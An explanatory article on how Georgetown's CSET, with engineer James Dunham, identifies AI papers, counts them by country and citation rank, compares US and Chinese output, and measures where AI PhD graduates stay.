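# James Dunham and CSET's Comparisons of US and Chinese AI Research Output

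## How does CSET identify AI papers and assign them to countries?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center at Georgetown University. Its work includes comparing how much artificial intelligence (AI) research the United States and China publish, and how often other researchers cite it. James Dunham helped build the tools behind the comparison. CSET's staff page, which now describes the job in the past tense, lists Dunham as an engineer in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Dunham's earlier doctoral work at MIT was on measurement problems in political science. CSET publishes much of its data through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Documentation* credits Dunham with work on the classifiers that identify AI papers, the modeling of research fields, the citation percentiles and the matching of authors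 to institutions. Colleagues shared all of this work, and many of the US–China studies that rely on it have other authors.

Counting a country's AI papers requires deciding which papers are about AI, and the field has no agreed boundary. A hospital team that trains a neural network to spot tumors may publish in a radiology journal, and a statistician may study the same kind of network without ever writing "artificial intelligence". *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, by Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), reports that CSET's researchers had no solution when the center opened in 2019. The common method was a keyword search, which is easy to start but hard to keep up because the field's vocabulary changes within a few years and technical abstracts often use terms too obscure to appear on a keyword list.

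### Learning the boundary from arXiv

In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) avoided having to define AI themselves by using subject tags from the preprint site arXiv. Researchers choose these tags from a fixed list when they upload papers, and volunteer editors check the choices. Papers with at least one of six tags served as positive examples of AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language (NLP), computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems, and robotics. The rest of arXiv supplied the negative examples. This gave 107,380 AI papers from 2010 to 2019, with roughly nine non-AI papers for each.

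Dunham and colleagues next converted each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content. They used SciBERT, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI had already trained on scientific text. They then trained a classifier on the embeddings and tags to predict whether a paper carried an AI tag, and ran it on papers without such tags, first in the commercial database Web of Science. The second version of their paper added two more databases, Digital Science Dimensions and Microsoft Academic Graph.

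CSET counts a paper as AI if it would probably receive an AI tag on arXiv were it uploaded there, which is how CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)* explains the rule to its users. The definition changes as researchers change their tagging habits, so nobody has to rewrite a query. It also reflects the arXiv community's view of what counts as AI.

Dunham and colleagues tested the arXiv classifier on tagged papers held back from training. They reported precision (the share of flagged papers that truly are AI), recall (the share of true AI papers that the method flags) and F1, the harmonic mean of the two. F1 is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either one is low. For comparison, they also tested a list of about a hundred keywords and a hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier that uses machine learning to weight its keywords. Stanford's AI Index had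 used the Elsevier method in its annual report.

| Method, tested on arXiv papers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv classifier (SciBERT) | .83 | .85 | .84 |
| Keyword search | .76 | .43 | .55 |
| Elsevier hybrid | .74 | .49 | .59 |

(The overview in the paper's first version gives Elsevier an F1 of .66, but a precision of .74 and a recall of .49 work out to .59. The abstract of the second version gives no Elsevier figure.)

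The two older methods fall short mainly on recall. Each misses more than half of the papers that their authors tagged as AI on arXiv. Part of the classifier's lead comes from being trained on arXiv tags, which were also the standard for the test, while the keyword list was not tuned to them. But it is hard to attribute a gap of 25 points or more to that alone.

### What a test on arXiv leaves open

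CSET wants to label papers in all of science, but arXiv is mostly computer science, mathematics and physics. A rough calculation shows how this difference could lower the classifier's precision. Of 1,000 arXiv papers, about 100 are AI. The classifier finds 85 of them and wrongly flags about 17 of the other 900, so its precision is 83 percent. If only 40 in 1,000 papers in a broader database were AI and the classifier erred at the same rates, it would find 34 and wrongly flag about 19, and precision would fall to about 65 percent. The real figure could be better or worse. Papers on cell biology are easy to reject, but a statistics-heavy article on crop yields resembles little in the classifier's training data.

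Dunham and colleagues acknowledged that they had no labeled papers from outside arXiv, so they checked which journals and fields the models' labels fell in. The machine learning model flagged 98 percent of articles in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, the computer vision model flagged 99 percent of those in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*, and each subject model flagged about 1 percent or less of microbiology papers. The researchers also left out Web of Science categories that arXiv hardly covers. The flag rates are sensible for the core of the field and for distant subjects, but they are much weaker evidence of how well the models classify the papers in between, where the definition of AI matters most.

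In *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) applied all three methods to English-language articles published since 2010. The classifier found 1.73 million AI papers, Elsevier's method 1.42 million and the keywords 1.08 million, but all three flagged only 19 percent of the papers that any of them flagged. Among the most-cited 1 percent, this overlap rose to 32 percent.

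In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) compared keywords and a newer classifier with two other methods of finding AI papers. "Fields of study" score a paper by how closely its text resembles Wikipedia articles about a field, and research clusters are groups of papers that cite one another unusually often. They measured what share of 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method recognized. They then ran all four methods over 72.6 million papers in CSET's collection and looked at which countries the flagged papers came from.

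| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers | Flagged papers with a US institution | Flagged papers with a Chinese institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 50% | 13% | 44% |
| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 44% | 13% | 41% |
| Research clusters | 89% | 72% | 76% | 13% | 35% |
| arXiv classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% | 14% | 38% |

The last two columns matter most for comparing countries. The American share hardly changes with the method, while China's ranges over nine points. Language explains part of that range. The keyword list included 35 Chinese terms, so it could find papers with no English text, which the classifier cannot read.

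The 81 percent may overstate the classifier's performance, because many of the conference papers are also on arXiv and some were in its training data. It may also understate it, because the test counts every paper at these conferences as AI. One of the classifier's misses is a study of an anonymous online drug market from a conference on the World Wide Web, which it seems to have been right to reject.

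### Newer models, and labels from GPT

By the 2023 study, CSET had replaced SciBERT with SPECTER, a related model that also draws on citations between papers. The classifier's F1 on arXiv rose from .84 to .88, but the new model accounts for little of the increase. When Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham trained both models on the same sample of arXiv papers in *AI on AI* (2024), SciBERT reached .87 and SPECTER .88. The larger change was in the supply of examples, since the number of AI-tagged papers on arXiv had grown by 130 percent since the classifier's first version.

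Toney-Wails and colleagues mainly wanted training data from all of science without paying experts to label it. ArXiv couldn't provide this because its negative examples all come from technical fields. So they asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, to label the papers. They tried nine prompts, which cast the model as a reader, a researcher or an expert and gave it more or less guidance on doubtful cases. The guidance helped GPT-3.5-Turbo considerably, and the choice of persona hardly mattered. With the better prompts, GPT-4 agreed with arXiv's tags 94 percent of the time. Toney-Wails and colleagues suspected that memorization explained some of this agreement, since the GPT models may have seen the same papers and tags in training.

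They then had GPT label about 76,000 papers from the open database OpenAlex and trained a new SPECTER classifier on those labels. They tested it against the arXiv-trained classifier on about 50,800 papers from the same 13 conferences. The new classifier labeled 82 percent of the papers correctly, and the arXiv-trained one 73 percent.

The nine-point gain doesn't show that the new classifier was better overall, because the test contained no papers that counted as non-AI. Accuracy on such a set is the same as recall, so a program that called every paper AI would score 100 percent. On a held-out set of GPT's own labels, which did include non-AI papers, the new classifier had a recall of .92 and a precision of only .70, so it was probably flagging more papers of both kinds. CSET treated the work as an experiment, and the classifier that ETO describes today is still SPECTER trained on arXiv tags.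 Separate models identify papers in computer vision, NLP and robotics, and any paper flagged by one of them also counts as AI.

### The corpus and its missing Chinese journals

CSET runs the classifier over what it now calls the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles from several databases. Because the same article often appears in more than one database, CSET's software merges two records if they match on two of four items (title, abstract, reference list and digital identifier), or on one of the four plus the year or the authors' last names. It also merges records from the same year if their text is nearly identical. Preprints count as articles, which matters for AI because company laboratories often report their latest work on arXiv. These preprints can be among the highly cited AI papers, and CSET gives OpenAI's preprint on "deep double descent"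 as an example.

The databases in the corpus have changed, which affects its coverage of China. CSET originally and deliberately included China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language journals. Daniel Chou's *Counting AI Research* (2022), a CSET data brief, presents trends in AI papers with and without CNKI, because Chou expected analysts who lacked the database to get different results. In a separate analysis covering 2010 to 2020, CSET found that authors at China's Ministry of Public Security had published more AI research in CNKI's journals than in all the rest of the corpus. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020), RAND researchers Ish, Lohn and Curriden found 4,365 results for "machine learning" in Scopus, a mainly English-language database, and 10,733 in CNKI. They judged that English-only data probably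 underestimates China's output significantly.

CNKI was among CSET's sources in July 2023 but was no longer listed by December 2024. ETO says this is because it and many other organizations outside China can no longer access such sources. The corpus now draws on The Lens, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv and Papers with Code.

A second change came in October 2025, when CSET dropped Web of Science in favor of more open data and lost about 7 percent of publications. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on totals, so it should not bias the comparison much. The same update introduced a new method of matching authors to institutions, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, lowering some publication counts. If a country's total differs between a 2024 download and a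 2026 one, the cause may be these changes rather than its research output.

CSET runs the classifier only on English titles and abstracts of papers from 2010 onward. In 2022 CSET compensated for the language limit in its country tracker by adding papers that matched English or Chinese key phrases. In 2023 Schoeberl and colleagues still recommended keywords for Chinese text, though they had not tested how well the Chinese terms worked. The current AI tags have no keyword supplement. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's counts, warns readers about the English-only rule and the limited coverage of Chinese journals.

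The lost journals are probably the larger of these two gaps. Chinese journals often print an English title or abstract next to the Chinese one, and in the 2023 comparison 19 percent of the papers that the arXiv classifier flagged had Chinese text as well as English. The classifier could process those papers as long as CSET had them, but once the source disappears, CSET loses any that no other database carries.

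CSET's current figures therefore undercount China's total output, by an amount that nobody can now measure from the corpus itself. The effect on highly cited papers is probably much smaller. Articles in Chinese-language journals presumably get most of their citations from other such articles, which are also missing, and few would have passed a cut-off set by the English-language literature. Leaving them out may even raise China's average, since the remaining papers are the ones the rest of the world reads.

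About 28 percent of the institutions in the corpus also have no country attached, and ETO warns that the most recent two years of data may be materially incomplete. Neither gap obviously biases the comparison toward the US or China.

### Citation percentiles and national totals

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so CSET ranks each paper against others from the same year. A paper at the 90th percentile has more citations than about 90 percent of the papers in its comparison group. The comparison group varies. ETO's standard percentile ranks a paper against all papers published that year, in any subject. Murdick and colleagues ranked AI papers only against each other and took the top 1 percent. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output* uses percentiles calculated within subject fields for machine learning and NLP papers. If AI papers attract more citations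 than the average for science, more than a tenth of them will pass an all-science 90th percentile, so more AI papers will count as "highly cited" than if they were ranked only against each other.

Citation counts also vary by database. Web of Science recorded fewer citations than Microsoft Academic Graph for three-quarters of the articles that appeared in both. Murdick and colleagues used the highest count available and included every paper tied at the cut-off. They calculated that China overtook the United States in the top 1 percent in 2018, whereas the Allen Institute for AI had projected 2025. They listed their handling of citation counts and ties, their definition of AI and their matching of institutions to countries among the possible reasons for the difference.

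In the last step, CSET assigns each paper to a country based on the institution where an author worked at the time of publication, whatever the author's nationality, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total. Three rules are in use for papers with authors in more than one country. Full counting gives each country one whole paper if at least one author works at an institution there. Fractional counting divides the paper among countries according to their shares of its authors. The third rule leaves joint papers out.

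In an invented example of 11 papers, three have authors only in China, four have authors only in the United States, and four are joint papers, each with three authors in China and one in the United States.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Leaving out joint papers | 4 | 3 |
| Fractional counting | 4 + (4 × ¼) = 5 | 3 + (4 × ¾) = 6 |

The United States leads under two of the rules and China leads under the third, even though the papers and authors are the same. Full counting also produces 15 national credits from 11 papers, so the two countries' totals do not add up to the world's output.

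In 2020, Murdick and colleagues excluded papers with affiliations in more than one of China, the United States and the European Union from every region's count. They reported that this made little difference, because only about 4 percent of AI papers had such mixed affiliations. CSET's later work uses full counting, on the grounds that nobody can observe how much each co-author contributed. Fractional counting assumes that all of them contributed equally. The choice matters more for highly cited papers, where joint work is common. Among AI papers above the 90th citation percentile in 2021, CSET found that 28 percent of those with an American institution and about 17 percent of those with a Chinese one were US–China collaborations.

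The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, counts fractionally. For 2018 to 2022, it found China ahead in highly cited machine learning papers, while CSET found the United States ahead. The two also used different databases, different ways of finding the papers and different comparison groups for the percentiles, so one cannot tell from these results how much of the disagreement came from the counting rule.

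## Which country leads in AI papers, citations and highly cited work?

China publishes far more AI papers than the United States, and Chinese papers collect more citations in total, but the average American paper is cited more often than the average Chinese one. CSET's latest figures are in ETO's Research Almanac, an online dashboard of English-language research. The dashboard now covers papers published from 2019 to 2024, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Papers count as Chinese or American based on where their authors worked, and a joint paper counts for both countries.

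| AI papers, 2019–2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 459,932 | 261,681 |
| Share of world total | 25% | 14% |
| Growth, 2019 to 2024 | 119% | 35% |
| Citations per paper | 22.3 | 33.9 |
| Papers in the top-cited 10% | 59,577 | 43,026 |
| Share of the top-cited 10% | 33% | 24% |

Multiplying papers by citations per paper gives China about 10.3 million citations and the United States about 8.9 million. China has 76 percent more papers but only 16 percent more citations. Joint papers inflate both totals by the same amount, so they don't affect the gap of 1.4 million citations.

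American papers average more citations partly because they tend to be older. China's yearly output more than doubled over the period, so more of its papers are recent and have had little time to collect citations. ETO corrects for this in its top-cited group by picking the most-cited 10 percent of each year's papers separately. About 16 percent of American papers and 13 percent of Chinese papers make that group. An American paper is about 1.3 times as likely to be in it, whereas American papers average 1.5 times as many citations. Some of the difference between these ratios may also come from a few enormously cited American papers, which raise the average but count only once each in the top 10 percent.

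Both countries' shares of the world total are probably too low, because ETO's total includes papers whose authors' countries it cannot identify. Our World in Data republishes yearly counts for 2016 to 2024 from CSET's Country Activity Tracker, which draws on the same collection of papers. Percentages calculated from those counts will not match the Almanac's, because Our World in Data gets its world total by adding up the countries' counts. This method counts papers with authors in different countries more than once and omits papers with no known country.

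### Computer vision and language research

Computer vision accounts for 70 percent of China's lead over the United States in number of AI papers. ETO lists 201,008 Chinese papers on the subject, 35 percent of the world's total, and 62,601 American ones, fewer than India has. Without computer vision, China would have about 259,000 AI papers and the United States 199,000.

The Almanac has separate pages for natural language processing and for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. ETO's update also gives figures for "autonomy", which covers self-driving technology and systems in which several agents cooperate. For each subject, the top-cited 10 percent is the most-cited tenth of papers on that subject alone.

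| Papers, 2019–2024 | China, all papers | US, all papers | China, top-cited 10% | US, top-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 18% | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| Large language models | 29% | 15% | 24% | 22% |
| Autonomy | 19% | 18% | 26% | 26% |

China has nearly twice as many papers on large language models as the United States, but only slightly more in the top-cited group. About 8 percent of Chinese papers are in that group, compared with 14 percent of American papers and a world average of 10 percent. American papers average 80 citations and Chinese papers 37, so the United States also leads in total citations, by about 1.6 million to 1.4 million. Age matters here as well, because Chinese output on language models grew by 691 percent and American output by 288 percent, and newer papers have had less time to be cited. But even within the top-cited group, American papers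 average 426 citations and Chinese papers 273.

In language processing more broadly, China has only recently overtaken the United States in number of papers. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reported a slight American lead in that field when an earlier edition of the Almanac covered 2017 to 2022. China now has 34,592 papers and the United States has 29,753. The United States still publishes more on AI in medicine, with 21 percent of papers to China's 15 percent.

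### Why the date of China's overtaking varies

China passed the United States in number of AI papers in 2006, according to Cady and Etzioni's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019). Cady and Etzioni worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, and analyzed more than two million papers published up to the end of 2018.

The date for highly cited papers is much less certain. Besides Cady and Etzioni, CSET has tried to determine it in three publications. These are Murdick and colleagues' 2020 comparison of AI definitions, Acharya and Dunn's 2022 brief *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, and a 2023 update of that brief's comparison, *Studying Tech Competition Through Research Output*.

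| Source | Cut-off | How it selected AI papers | When China drew level or passed the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 10% | Subject labels in Microsoft Academic Graph | 2020 (projected) |
| Cady and Etzioni | Top 1% | Subject labels in Microsoft Academic Graph | 2025 (projected) |
| Murdick and colleagues | Top 1% | arXiv classifier | 2018 |
| Acharya and Dunn | Top 5% | Research clusters | 2019 |
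| CSET's 2023 update | Top 10% | arXiv classifier | 2016 |

Differences in citation cut-offs explain some of the spread in results. Murdick and colleagues tried several cut-offs and found that looser ones generally gave China a larger share. On that pattern, China should have caught up in the top 5 percent before the top 1 percent, but the two CSET studies found the reverse, so their other choices must have mattered too.

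The crossing dates differ most for the top 1 percent, ranging from 2018 to 2025. Cady and Etzioni projected the later date by drawing a straight line through each country's share over the previous five years and extending the lines until they met. Their data dated from February 2019, so papers from 2018 had been out for at most 14 months. Many papers that new have the same small number of citations, so the way an analyst breaks ties can decide which ones make the top 1 percent. Murdick and colleagues kept all the tied papers. They also combined three databases and reported that the choice of database moved the crossing dates by one to three years.

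The two teams also studied largely different papers. The label Cady and Etzioni used and CSET's arXiv classifier overlapped by only 29 percent. Murdick and colleagues' own three methods agreed on just 19 percent.

The studies also differ in how they assign papers to countries. Cady and Etzioni counted an institution as American if its website ended in .com or .edu, a rule that misses American laboratories with .gov or .org addresses. They counted an institution as Chinese if its website ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of a list of place and university names. They also counted any paper written in Simplified Chinese as Chinese. Murdick and colleagues used recorded locations, and the two methods gave different results for 10 percent of papers.

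Murdick and colleagues left out joint papers, which may have played a part. Leaving out US–China papers cannot change which of the two is ahead, because it removes the same papers from both counts, but leaving out papers shared with the European Union can. According to Acharya and Dunn, the United States has closer ties than China to other leading producers of AI research, so it probably lost more highly cited papers this way, which would have made China overtake it earlier in the data.

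A 2021 question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative provides a little evidence for this. It asked forecasters to predict how many top-1-percent papers China would have for each American one. The organizers used the same classifier and the same three databases but counted joint papers for both countries. In September 2021 they still described China as behind but closing the gap. Newer citation data could also have changed the result. The organizers later voided the question because the dataset was no longer available.

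Murdick and colleagues' dates for individual fields need similar caution. By their count, China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017 and in robotics in 2019, but had not passed it in language processing. They collected their data between December 2019 and February 2020, when most of the robotics papers behind the 2019 date were less than a year old. The language result has held up better, as the United States still leads in highly cited language papers in the newest Almanac figures.

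### From parity in 2019 to a Chinese lead

Acharya and Dunn found that China's output of top-5-percent papers rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019. According to CSET's 2023 update, they selected papers by research cluster instead of applying the arXiv classifier to each paper. The classifier probably still affected the selection indirectly, because CSET judges a cluster's relevance to AI by the share of its papers labeled as AI. CSET's *Locating AI Research in the Map of Science* calls a cluster "advanced AI research" when that share is above 50 percent, as it was for one medical cluster on spotting skin cancer in images. Selecting whole clusters includes their unlabeled papers and misses AI papers scattered through other subjects.

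Acharya and Dunn also counted papers at 13 leading AI conferences, where reviewers select the papers. Between 2010 and 2019, China's share rose from 13 to 31 percent, and the American share slipped from 55 to 51 percent. In 2019, when the two countries were level on highly cited papers, the United States therefore still had a clear lead at the conferences. The conference list is weighted toward core AI research, whereas citation counts also include applied work published in journals. Acharya and Dunn found a similar split between subjects. China was strong in research clusters on computer vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while the United States was strong in new deep learning algorithms and in AI ethics and safety.

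Acharya and Dunn found that 35 percent of the citations to highly cited Chinese papers came from outside China, and that the number was rising. This rules out the suspicion of some observers that Chinese papers ranked highly only because Chinese researchers cited each other. But about two-thirds of the citations still came from within China, and American papers drew more from abroad.

CSET's 2023 update used the classifier again and found China ahead in the top 10 percent of papers by citations from 2016. Joint US–China papers, which count toward both countries' totals, made up 28 percent of highly cited American papers in 2021 but only about 17 percent of highly cited Chinese papers, so China's total must have been about 1.6 times as large (28 ÷ 17). For 2019, Acharya and Dunn had found a joint share of 24 percent for both countries, as expected if the two totals were equal.

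Without papers co-written with Americans, China's lead in 2021 would have been wider, at about 1.9 to 1, so American co-authors don't explain the lead either. CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers without any international collaboration, even though, across all fields from 2010 to 2022, only 10 percent of such Chinese papers were highly cited, compared with 33 percent of those with foreign partners.

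The earlier Almanac edition conflicts with the 2023 update. ETO reported that 36 percent of top-cited AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and 31 percent had Chinese authors, but the update had China ahead throughout those years. Both used the top 10 percent, though possibly of different groups. The Almanac ranks AI papers against each other. If the update used CSET's ranking against all of science, its cut-off was probably looser, which tends to help China. The update also drew on Chinese-language journals that CSET no longer has. It is hard to say whether these two differences are enough to turn an American lead into a large Chinese one.

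Like the update, the newest edition puts China ahead, with 33 percent to the United States' 24. Research published in 2023 and 2024 is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because both editions cover 2019 to 2022, and those years supply roughly half of the papers in the newer one. If the figures for those years had stayed the same, the American share would have had to fall to about 15 percent in 2023 and 2024 to bring the average down to 24, which is implausible. CSET changed databases in 2025 and adopted a new way of matching authors to institutions. These changes probably account for part of the reversal, so comparing the two editions does not give a reliable trend.

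### Counts from outside CSET

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) and CSET disagreed about which country led in machine learning from 2018 to 2022. They also disagreed about language processing, where CSET found an American lead and ASPI found the United States and China about level. CSET found that the United States led in both fields but that China led in AI as a whole. China's heavy output in computer vision could explain this difference. But the two fields are not strictly parts of the overall total, because CSET used the arXiv classifier only for the overall figure and a different system of subject labels for the fields.

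ASPI's later results also favor China. ASPI ranked China first in advanced data analytics, with 33.2 percent of highly cited papers from 2019 to 2023, Computer Weekly reported in *China dominates AI and advanced analytics research*.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses a different collection of papers and a different classifier from CSET's. It takes English-language papers from OpenAlex and identifies AI research with the CSO Classifier, which matches titles and abstracts to a list of about 15,000 computer science topics. It counts only AI papers within computer science, about 258,000 of them for 2024. Like CSET, it credits a joint paper to every country involved.

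| AI Index, 2024 | China | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers | 17.8% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| Share of AI citations | 20.6% | 19.5% | 12.6% |

The American share of papers looks tiny partly because 39.3 percent of all papers have no known country. Among papers with a known country, China's share is about 29 percent and the American share is about 12 percent. The unknown portion jumped in 2024, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the database's records. The American share fell by 3 percentage points that year, and some of that fall may be due to missing information. This problem has less effect on comparisons of citations per paper. In both this data and the Almanac, the United States received about 1.5 times as many citations per paper as China.

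China still leads in volume under fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among its authors' countries. Hung (2025) applied this method to OpenAlex data in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*. China's share rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 percent to under 25 percent. The 2025 figures are provisional. Hung also found that China had recently taken the lead in high-impact papers.

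The United States keeps its lead only at the very top of the citation rankings. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, a far narrower group than the top 1 percent. For 2021, 64 of them had American authors and 33 had Chinese ones. For 2024, the counts were 46 and 41, and the order could still change as the papers collect more citations.

Even that lead depends on whether Hong Kong is counted as part of China. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 of the top 100 papers in 2024, whereas Cady and Etzioni counted Hong Kong institutions as Chinese. Some of the 15 papers presumably have mainland co-authors and are already among China's 41. If at least six do not, China and Hong Kong together have more of the 100 most-cited papers than the United States.

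## Where do AI researchers train, work and stay?

Paper counts go by an author's workplace, so they don't show where researchers come from. Yang Zhilin finished his undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and then went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for a PhD. In 2023 he returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi language models. His papers from Carnegie Mellon count as American, and anything he publishes from Moonshot counts as Chinese. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that even researchers who went back to China had first spent years publishing at US institutions.

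Counting AI researchers by origin instead of workplace reverses the ranking of the United States and China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference, and treats the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a rough proxy for origin.

| NeurIPS 2019 authors | China | United States | Europe |
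|---|---|---|---|
| By country of undergraduate degree | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| By country of workplace | 11% | 59% | 10% |

Among the authors at US institutions, 27 percent had an undergraduate degree from China and 31 percent had one from the United States. US output therefore depends heavily on people who came from abroad and stayed. Dunham co-wrote five CSET studies of how many stay. The studies use surveys, doctoral records and career histories rather than the arXiv classifier, and their main measure is the stay rate, the share of foreign graduates who remain in the country where they earned their degree.

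### Recent AI graduates

In *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), CSET's Remco Zwetsloot, Dunham, Zachary Arnold and Tina Huang examined the careers of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities. About 90 percent of the international graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The five-year figure was 91 percent for Chinese graduates, according to a *Foreign Policy* article that CSET quotes, and around 75 percent for Europeans. Most of those who left went to American allies and partners, such as Britain, Canada and Singapore, and fewer than a fifth went to China.

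The five-year figure is probably based on a small part of the sample. CSET focused on people who graduated between 2014 and 2018, and only the earliest of them had graduated at least five years before 2019.

Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot then surveyed graduates of the 20 top-ranked US programs and reported the results in *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020) and *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (2020). They found nearly 3,500 AI graduates by searching dissertations for about 100 keywords and removing false matches by hand. They had email addresses for 2,325 of them, and 254 of those (11 percent) answered.

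Of the respondents, 83 percent worked in the United States. Aiken and colleagues call this similar to the 2019 result, but 58 percent of their respondents were US citizens. Of the 108 who were not, 76 (70 percent) worked in the United States. This is weak evidence against the higher 2019 figure, because the sample is small and has too many academics (54 percent, against 34 percent in the 2019 career data).

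The survey is even weaker evidence about Chinese graduates. People then working in China made up 17 percent of the graduates whose email addresses the team could not find, but only 1 percent of those whose addresses it did find. The survey therefore reached almost nobody who had gone back to China. The 2019 career data may have the same problem to a lesser degree, if returnees are also harder to trace online.

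Eighty-six percent of respondents said they were "not at all likely" ever to move to China. Most of them had no connection to the country. Of the 21 respondents born there, 15 (71 percent) saw some likelihood of returning at some point in their careers. Fifteen people are too few for a forecast, and many of them may never go, but their answers suggest more openness to moving to China than the headline figure does.

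Of the 43 respondents who worked abroad, half gave family reasons for leaving the United States, 35 percent cited research opportunities elsewhere and 23 percent cited immigration. Sixty percent of non-citizens working in the United States reported significant difficulties with its immigration system, while 12 percent of non-citizens working in other countries reported difficulties there. Aiken and colleagues found that 44 percent of international graduates working in the United States counted immigration among their main concerns when choosing their first job after the PhD, and 61 percent counted salary.

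### Intended and actual stays

The other two CSET studies cover PhD graduates in all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), so they include far more people but give no separate figures for AI. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) uses the National Science Foundation's Survey of Earned Doctorates, which goes to everyone who earns a PhD at a US university, about 55,000 people a year. More than 90 percent respond, and the survey includes a question about where they intend to live in the year after graduation.

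Computer science is the category closest to AI. Nearly 95 percent of Chinese computer science graduates in 2016 and 2017 intended to stay, compared with about 88 percent of all international graduates in the field. In early data for 2018, from about half of the eventual respondents, the Chinese figure was 90 percent.

In *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022) used another of the foundation's surveys, the Survey of Doctorate Recipients, to measure how many graduates actually stayed. The 2017 survey went to a sample of 124,580 people who already had PhDs. Of the roughly 178,000 international students who earned STEM PhDs from 2000 to 2015, 77 percent were living in the United States in February 2017. The rate was about 90 percent for Chinese graduates (50,000 out of 55,000), 87 percent for Indians and 66 percent for everyone else.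 For computer science and mathematics combined, the rate across all nationalities was 76 percent.

Combining the two studies' country figures, weighted by number of graduates, shows how well graduates' intentions to stay predicted whether they stayed. The last row includes intentions up to 2017 but actual stays only up to 2015.

| Year of PhD | Chinese: intended to stay | Chinese: in the US in 2017 | Other countries except India: intended to stay | Other countries except India: in the US in 2017 |
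|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 95% | 94% | 70% | 60% |
| 2006–2011 | 91% | 88% | 72% | 65% |
| 2012 onward | 87% | 90% | 75% | 73% |

Chinese graduates did almost exactly what they had said they would, even more than a decade later. Graduates from other countries left over time, so the gap is widest for the oldest group. This fits Corrigan and colleagues' finding that most Chinese and Indian graduates who leave do so right after the PhD, while others leave gradually. The fall in Chinese graduates' intentions to stay also looks less like a recent reverse brain drain, because Zwetsloot and colleagues found that most of it happened before 2010 and that the rate then held roughly steady until 2017.

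The actual stay rates may be somewhat too high, because people who have moved abroad are less likely to answer an American survey. Corrigan and colleagues first used the 2019 wave but switched to the 2017 wave after the foundation warned of this bias. The overall rate was about 77 percent in both waves.

Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used publication records instead of surveys in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*. They matched about 800,000 STEM PhD graduates from 1980 to 2019 to their later papers and took each person's location from the institution named on those papers. About 10 percent had left the United States within five years and 25 percent within 15. Among those with AI-related dissertations, between 20 and 30 percent had left within 15 years. About half of the recent leavers went to Asia, and 40 percent of those who chose East or South Asia went to China.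 Roughly a fifth of recent leavers therefore went to China, close to CSET's figure for AI.

Shvadron and colleagues describe their leave rates as consistent with the surveys, but their long-term figures are hard to reconcile with CSET's. Their percentages include American graduates, unlike CSET's. About 43 of every 100 STEM graduates in the early 2000s were foreign nationals. Corrigan and colleagues found that 27 percent of the international graduates from those years had left by 2017, or about 12 of the 43. Shvadron and colleagues found that about 25 of every 100 graduates had left. The other 13 would have to be Americans, nearly a quarter of the 57 in the group, although 97 percent of American graduates at the time intended to stay.

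This may be partly because Shvadron and colleagues include only people with at least five publications. A graduate who joined an American company and stopped publishing appears in CSET's data but not in theirs. Researchers who keep publishing may move abroad more often, and the survey may have missed some people who left. In either case, 77 percent probably overstates the stay rate of the people who write the papers.

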